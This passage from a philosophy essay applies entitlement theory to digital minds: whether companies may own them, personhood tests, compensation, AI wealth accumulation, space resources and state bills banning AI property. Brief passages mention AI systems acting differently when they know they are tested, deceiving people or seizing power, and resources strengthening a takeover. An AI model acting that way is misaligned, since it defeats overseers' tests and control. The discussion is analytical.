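Parents have some authority over their children without owning them, and a maker might claim the same over an immature mind. Jeske (1996), in *Libertarianism, self-ownership, and motherhood*, suggests that a suitable conception of self-ownership can support a mother's presumptive right to care for her child. Farrow could similarly ask to be the guardian of a mind it is still training, and to be offered that role before any other company.

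Andersson gives parents a weaker claim to their child. She argues that because they do not own the child, someone else may in principle take it from them if he offers it at least as good a chance of growing into an autonomous adult. She adds that almost any real abduction would be wrong, since the child would suffer severely on learning of it.

Bostrom and Shulman think that transferring a digital mind from one computer to another can preserve what matters to it in survival, and that the transfer need not be wrong if the mind consents. If a rival company offers Moss a better home and Moss accepts, the rival has stolen nothing from Farrow. But if the rival secretly copies Moss and puts the copy to work, it has done something worse than infringe Farrow's copyright. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating digital minds can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking.

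### Which digital minds are persons

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) defend a test of personhood that resembles Nozick's but comes from Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*. On this test, a person has two moral powers. The first is a *sense of justice*, the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The second is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a *conception of the good*, a view of what makes one's life worthwhile.

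They argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The hardest part of the sense of justice to attribute to an unfeeling machine is acting from principle, as opposed to obeying while obedience pays. But Rawls wanted to exclude people who would abandon fair terms as soon as the balance of power shifted in their favour. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar infer that a commitment counts if it holds when it becomes inconvenient, whatever it feels like. Researchers could test this by placing a system in the majority in a series of votes, then in the minority, and checking whether it applied the same principles throughout. (They acknowledge that a system might behave differently if it realised it was in a test.)

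To illustrate a conception of the good, they describe an artist who is devoted to her work and does not care whether she is happy. Her life can go well or badly by her own standards, regardless of how she feels. A system that felt nothing could also have such aims, like making discoveries or helping people in need, and could achieve them or fail.

One might object that nothing is good *for* a being without feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this objection relies on a disputed theory of welfare. Rawls could not build such a theory into his conception of the person, because he wanted people with very different philosophies to be able to share that conception. An entitlement theorist does not share this aim and could insist that only sentient beings have rights. But if she thinks that rights protect choices, as Nozick did, it is hard to see why a being that chooses must also have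 feelings in order to have rights.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that no present AI system has the two powers. Language models can discuss moral questions very capably but act on their conclusions inconsistently, and they cannot yet pursue a conception of the good as a human being does over a lifetime. A copy of a model that runs for a few minutes might conceivably be sentient, but it is doubtful that anything so brief could be a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also expect the powers to come from deliberate design, if they come at all, rather than simply appear as models improve. If they are right, the exception for persons does not yet threaten any company's ownership of its models.

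Their test could give Farrow a reason to build something slightly less than a person. If a mind must be able to revise its conception of the good to count as a person, Farrow could leave that ability out and keep title to the mind. On a choice-based theory, this would wrong nobody if Farrow did it from the start, because no person would ever have existed. But removing the ability from Moss after Moss had acquired it would be a grave injury.

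The parity test counts against letting Farrow keep such a mind as property. Some people have intellectual disabilities so severe that they will never have the two moral powers. Rawls counted children as persons because they have the potential to develop the powers, but he put off a full discussion of people who lack that potential, and Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum both criticised him for this. Whichever theory about these people is right, their parents do not own them. So lacking the powers can't be enough to make a being someone's property, though having them may be enough to rule out ownership. A sentient digital mind with the same psychology as a severely disabled person shouldn't be owned either. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view is compatible with this, since they accept that a being without the powers can matter morally, though they think we would owe it much less.

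Farrow might also give up its claim to own Moss and instead train it to hand over everything it earns. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system whose values come from training can be autonomous if it is able to revise them. They say the same of humans, whose values come largely from upbringing. On that view, Moss's generosity is its own as long as Moss could come to reject it.

This answer seems too lenient toward Farrow. Farrow used neither force nor fraud, since it shaped Moss's wishes before there was anybody to threaten or deceive. Yet if parents drilled a child from birth to sign over her wages when she turned eighteen, few people would think her signature settled the matter, even if she could in theory have refused. An entitlement theorist who relies on consent needs a rule about how far one party to a contract may design the other.

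### Compensation for early systems

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the AI systems that precede much more powerful ones may be owed compensation. An early system that is misaligned, with aims that conflict with those its developers intended, might deserve compensation for the restrictions that protect the public from it. A well-aligned system might deserve it for the great benefits it gives others. People could save copies of these systems and compensate them later, when strict safety measures are no longer necessary.

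A historical theory can recognise debts like these, because they depend on what people did to particular minds. Payment for restrictions is like the compensation that Nozick thought someone with epilepsy might deserve for being banned from driving. Suppose Moss is a person and has harmed nobody, but Farrow cuts it off from the internet because it might harm someone. The people made safer by the restriction owe Moss something for what it loses. They would owe much less, or nothing, to a mind they locked up after it had tried to attack them.

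The case for paying aligned systems needs a different basis from the one Bostrom and Shulman give. Nozick denied that receiving a benefit creates a debt. If Moss discovers a medicine and freely publishes the recipe, the patients owe Moss nothing. But if Farrow put Moss to work without its consent, Farrow took labour that belonged to Moss, and the principle of rectification requires Farrow to pay Moss for it.

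The amount could depend heavily on timing. If Moss kept a firm's books for three years when the job still paid £30,000 a year, it lost £90,000 in wages. A digital mind that did the same work after competition had pushed the wage down to £100 a year would have lost £300. Farrow may object that it would never have built Moss if it had expected to pay wages. But Farrow withheld each year's wages from a mind that already existed, just as Hale refused to pay the evicted farmers while their daughter was growing up poor. If creators owe support to the minds they create, Farrow also cannot deduct the cost of Moss's electricity.

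It is harder to say what Farrow owes for work Moss did before becoming a person. The law on children's earnings offers a precedent. Jackie Coogan earned several million dollars as a child film star in the 1920s, and found as an adult that his mother and stepfather had spent nearly all of it. Under California law at the time, a child's earnings belonged to the parents. The state changed the law in 1939 to let courts set aside part of a child actor's pay until adulthood.

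Farrow could likewise set money aside for an early system and keep a saved copy, in case someone later develops the copy into a person who can spend the money. But the adult Coogan was plainly the same individual as the boy in the films. If engineers retrain the saved copy so heavily that it shares no memories or aims with the system that did the work, the new person may have no better claim to the money than a stranger.

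## A digital mind that earns and acquires property

Suppose a court rules that Moss owns itself. Moss rents space on another company's server, advertises as a bookkeeper, and finds clients who together pay it £10,100 a year. It spends £100 a year on running costs and saves the rest. After ten years it has £100,000 and buys its own server and a stake in a solar farm.

Moss's clients owned the money they paid and chose to hire Moss, which is all Nozick's theory requires for Moss to have a just title to it. A human with the same savings would have no better claim to them. An entitlement theorist who calls taxing the surgeon forced labour must say the same about taxing Moss to support Joan, the unemployed bookkeeper. Someone who thinks owners owe Joan a decent minimum should tax Moss as much as a human with the same wealth.

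Moss's titles can have the same faults as a human's. If Moss buys ten acres from Ruth, it gets only the rights Ruth had, and the heirs of the families Hale evicted can still ask for the land back.

Copies raise a new problem about what Moss owns. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a set of copies may earn its living from intellectual property they all embody, and suggest that the law might have to restrict a single copy's right to sell it. If Moss makes ten copies and each mind is free to sell their shared bookkeeping methods, one sale could ruin the other ten. An entitlement theorist could treat them as joint owners, like siblings who inherit a house.

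### How digital minds could come to own most wealth

The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast. Humans start with 1,000 units of wealth and digital minds with none. Wealth earns its owner 5 per cent a year. Humans live on four fifths of their returns and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows by 1 per cent a year. Digital minds work for wages. After paying their running costs, they save a total of 5 units a year, and they reinvest all their returns. After t years, humans own 1,000 × 1.01^t units and digital minds own 100 × (1.05^t − 1).

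| Year | Humans own | Digital minds own | Digital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 1,220 | 165 | 12% |
| 40 | 1,489 | 604 | 29% |
| 60 | 1,817 | 1,768 | 49% |
| 80 | 2,217 | 4,856 | 69% |
| 100 | 2,705 | 13,050 | 83% |

Digital minds overtake humans in wealth in year 61. No one has stolen anything or broken a contract, and no one has been taxed. Humans paid for work they wanted done and spent most of what their wealth earned, much as Chamberlain's fans spent their quarters. An entitlement theorist can't object that the human share has fallen to 17 per cent, because the theory rejects patterned principles, including rules about what share a group should hold. The average human has also become richer in absolute terms, unless the human population has grown faster than human wealth.

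The result depends mainly on how much humans spend. If they reinvested all their returns, the digital share would never exceed one eleventh.

Limits on inheritance could make the difference larger. The tax Nozick proposed in *The Examined Life* would break up human fortunes every generation or two, and Steiner and Vallentyne would treat whatever people still own at death as abandoned. A digital mind that never shuts down never leaves an estate, so neither rule would apply to its savings. The same would be true of humans if they lived for a thousand years.

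There are also reasons to doubt that digital minds would catch up. If copies compete for work until wages fall to running costs, as in Joan's case, most digital minds will have nothing to save. Only those that have scarce skills or saved before wages fell will become rich. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that if labour's share of income shrinks, most income will come from capital and land, making it harder for anyone to catch up through work.

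Very fast growth might also favour whoever starts ahead. In a toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), so its growth rate keeps rising. A group one unit of time further along the same path has an economy e^(2t+1) times as large, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2. MacAskill and Moorhouse were discussing countries and companies, but if human owners started ahead, digital savers could fall further behind them every year.

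### Unowned resources in space

The savers in this illustration buy things that already have owners, but most of what people or digital minds might one day own has no owner yet. Bostrom and Shulman note that the vast majority of future resources, even within the Solar System, are in outer space, and conclude that existing territorial and property arrangements don't offer a stable framework. They think the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids countries to claim territory there, needs supplementing. Original acquisition, which on Earth mostly concerns people long dead, could therefore become a practical question again.

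Digital minds would have an advantage in space because they need no air, food or return journey. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the first successful missions to other stars need not carry living humans. They estimate that we could reach about 10 billion galaxies, and that accelerating a one-kilogram probe towards each of them at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. They also think that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, so the first arrivals could keep what they took.

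It is unclear how much a probe could acquire by landing. Nozick raised the problem for Locke's theory by asking whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars comes to own the plot, the whole planet or the entire uninhabited universe. If landing were enough to claim a galaxy, one well-organised launch could claim nearly everything. Requiring the probe to work on what it claims would slow this down, but a probe that can build copies of itself could still do enough work to claim a great deal.

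Who owns the result depends on whether the probe carries a person. A mining company that sends an ordinary robot to an asteroid acquires whatever the robot digs up, as a farmer does with a plough. If the company hires Moss to do the digging, it still owns the ore, because Moss agreed to work for it. But if Moss goes for itself, in a ship it bought with its savings, Moss owns the ore. The company might also send Moss without asking. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should use an AI for work without its informed consent if the AI is able to consent. A historical theorist should add that the company has taken Moss's labour, and so can't rely on that labour to claim the asteroid.

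MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a grab for space with the growth of Russia, which increased its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology. A historical theorist can condemn Russia's expansion because it took much of that land from people who lived there, but this objection doesn't apply to an asteroid, which has no inhabitants. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that whoever took offworld resources first could come to dominate everybody else without fighting them or making them worse off in absolute terms. They consider this a danger, but whoever did it would satisfy Nozick's proviso.

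### What digital minds would have to leave for humans

Without a proviso, digital minds that reach the asteroids first may take them all. Nozick's proviso would restrict them very little, because humans who stay on Earth lose only the chance to claim asteroids themselves, and Nozick did not count that loss. But if digital minds surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left the Earth in darkness, they would be like the owner of the last water hole in Nozick's example, and would have to let enough light through. They would give up very little sunlight by doing so, since the Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

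Under the historical baseline, Nozick's proviso gives digital minds no claim on human landowners. It does protect humans when digital minds are the owners, because humans could have lived in an unowned world.

An equal share rule would give humans far more. Suppose ten billion humans and ten billion digital minds exist when the first asteroids become usable. Humans would have a claim to half the asteroids' value, which digital miners could pay as rent, so no human would need to go into space. The procreator-pays rule would keep this half from shrinking as digital minds made copies, as long as the minds that made the copies could provide for them.

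Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum levels for humanity, and consider the case for each weaker than the one before. First, everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life. Second, everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. Third, existing humanity should control a significant fraction of all accessible natural resources and wealth, for example 10 per cent. If each galaxy has about 100 billion stars, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, the second minimum would give each person about a million stars. Eight billion people would then have less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total.

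The 10 per cent figure is a pattern, and Steiner and Vallentyne's objection to dividing resources between groups applies to it. But an entitlement theorist has less reason to resist a generous rule for space than one for Earth. Nobody owns the asteroids yet, so a rule that everyone adopts before the first claim takes nothing from an existing owner. It would be one of the terms on which people and digital minds first acquire resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly favour international agreements well before any race begins.

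Such an agreement would also bind digital minds that did not exist when humans made it. If humans used it to reserve nearly all of space for themselves, a digital mind created later could make the same complaint as a newcomer to a fully owned Earth.

### Proposals to let AI systems own property

MacAskill and Moorhouse list economic rights that a society might give to digital beings: to receive wages, hold property, make contracts with humans or other AIs, and sue humans who injure them. They give reasons for and against granting these rights. An AI system that had them would have less incentive to deceive people or seize power, because it could pursue its aims openly and would already be better off. But a system that had accumulated resources would start from a stronger position if it did try to take over. Even without a coordinated takeover, humans might gradually lose influence.

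The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein are more favourable to property and contract rights. According to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), they argue that advanced AI systems could usefully own property and enter contracts so that the law can hold them accountable. A court can't fine something that owns nothing. An AI agent that needs money or computing power for its goals, however, has a reason to obey a court that can take them away. The argument doesn't require the agent to be conscious, and corporations already respond to fines without being conscious themselves. (As AI Frontiers concedes, fines on a corporation work through human beings who fear losing money or going to prison.)

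These arguments appeal to how everyone else would benefit if AI systems owned property. If AI systems turned out to be safer without property, the arguments would no longer support giving them rights, but Moss would still have a claim to its savings.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard 2025) describes two kinds of legal person that lawyers already recognise. Corporations are fictional persons, which exist because the law creates them. Human beings are natural persons, whom the law only recognises, because their rights rest on facts about what they are. Legislators who decline to create a new kind of corporation wrong nobody. But if Moss is a self-owner, an entitlement theorist has to count it as a natural person, and a legislature that refuses to recognise it denies it rights it already has.

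Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose both kinds of personhood for frontier AI systems. They argue that natural personhood requires consciousness, which the architecture of current neural networks makes unlikely. Even if such a system were conscious, they argue, it would have the wrong sort of consciousness for personhood, partly because these systems increasingly operate in swarms. If Hoel and Aguirre are right, today's systems own neither themselves nor anything else. Their argument leaves more room for a faithful emulation of a human brain, which would have a different architecture.

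### Laws and bills against ownership by AI

Legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers. Four of these states, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, had enacted such laws by September 2026. Because AI systems currently have no legal rights, the laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognising any later.

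The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill that Representative Thad Claggett introduced in 2025, would make AI systems legally unable to own or control property of any kind, whether land, patents, bank accounts or digital assets. Any assets an AI system generates or manages would belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". The bill doesn't say who would own them if different people were responsible for development, deployment and operation. It would also declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes and prevent them from marrying or managing a company.

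The bill is unlikely to become law this session. The Ohio House's official page for it, *House Bill 469*, lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025 and no vote. Claggett chairs that committee, and in November 2026 he said that none of the eight AI bills before it was ready for a vote, as News 5 Cleveland reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. The session ends on 31 December, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will die, according to the National Law Review's *Ohio Lame Duck Legislative Update* (2026). Claggett or someone else would then have to reintroduce the bill.

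Many of the state bills share nearly identical wording, as *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* notes. A Missouri Senate bill would declare AI nonsentient and unable to own property, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026), but Missouri was not among the four states with such laws by September. Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959 would have barred AI from owning or controlling property. Its Senate companion failed in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *WI SB932 2025*. Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood 94 to 2 that month, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but the ban had not become law by September.

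Supporters mostly talk about responsibility. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he said he wanted to stop companies from blaming an AI system for something like a self-driving car crash. This is a good reason to keep companies liable. But it doesn't require a ban on AI property, since an employer can be liable for a driver's mistakes even though the driver owns a house.

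Claggett has also given a religious reason, that only human beings are made in God's image. A follower of Locke might find this appealing. But it would show that Moss isn't a self-owner, so it wouldn't help an entitlement theorist decide how to treat a digital mind that is one.

### Whether an entitlement theorist could accept the ban

Ohio's rule is consistent with any historical theory if the system is only a tool. A company owns the accounts its software prepares, just as a carpenter owns the table he makes with his hammer.

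Under the rule, the £100,000 that clients paid Moss would belong to Farrow, which developed Moss, or perhaps to the company whose server Moss rented. The surgeon lost a quarter of her pay to support Joan, but Moss would lose all of its pay, and none of it would go to Joan. In England, a married woman's wages similarly belonged to her husband until Parliament changed the law in 1870. If that was unjust to women who owned themselves, the rule would also be unjust to Moss.

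The ban would also apply to people who used to be human. The bill defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" by computational methods, which seems to include an emulation of a human brain. If the hospital scanned Joan and ran her emulation, anything the emulation earned would belong to the hospital.

An entitlement theorist might defend the ban as a precaution against takeover. But Nozick would require compensation for such a restriction, and nobody can compensate a mind that is not allowed to own anything. A narrower restriction would avoid this problem. If the state only kept AI systems out of the stock market, an option AI Frontiers mentions, it could pay Moss for the investments it had to forgo. The state could also appoint a trustee to manage an immature digital mind's money, as it does for a child. The money would still belong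 to the mind, whereas Ohio's bill would deny it both ownership and control.

The comparison with children is awkward for some legislatures because states with laws against AI personhood have also declared embryos to be people. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points this out and asks how they can justify treating the two differently. An embryo can't yet choose anything, so its claim to rights has to rest on its potential or its humanity. If potential is enough, these states need another reason to ignore it in a digital mind.

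Owners could exclude Moss without any ban. On Nozick's theory, they may refuse to hire it or sell to it, for any reason or none. They could also sell land on condition that no buyer ever resells it to a digital mind. If enough owners did so, Moss could keep its savings but would have little to spend them on, and only something like Mack's proviso on use would limit the owners. White homeowners in the United States used the same kind of condition to keep Black families out of whole neighbourhoods, and in 1948 the Supreme Court held that courts could not enforce it. If those families had a just complaint, even though each owner was only deciding what to do with his own land, then Moss would have one too.

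A defender of the ban could argue instead that property exists only because the law creates it, so legislators may decide who can have it. This is a serious view, but an entitlement theorist can't hold it, because it implies that legislators may decide that the surgeon owns only three quarters of her pay. It also implies that a legislature elected mostly by digital minds may pass Ohio's bill with humans in place of AI systems, and assign each human's savings to whoever was responsible for her development, presumably her parents.
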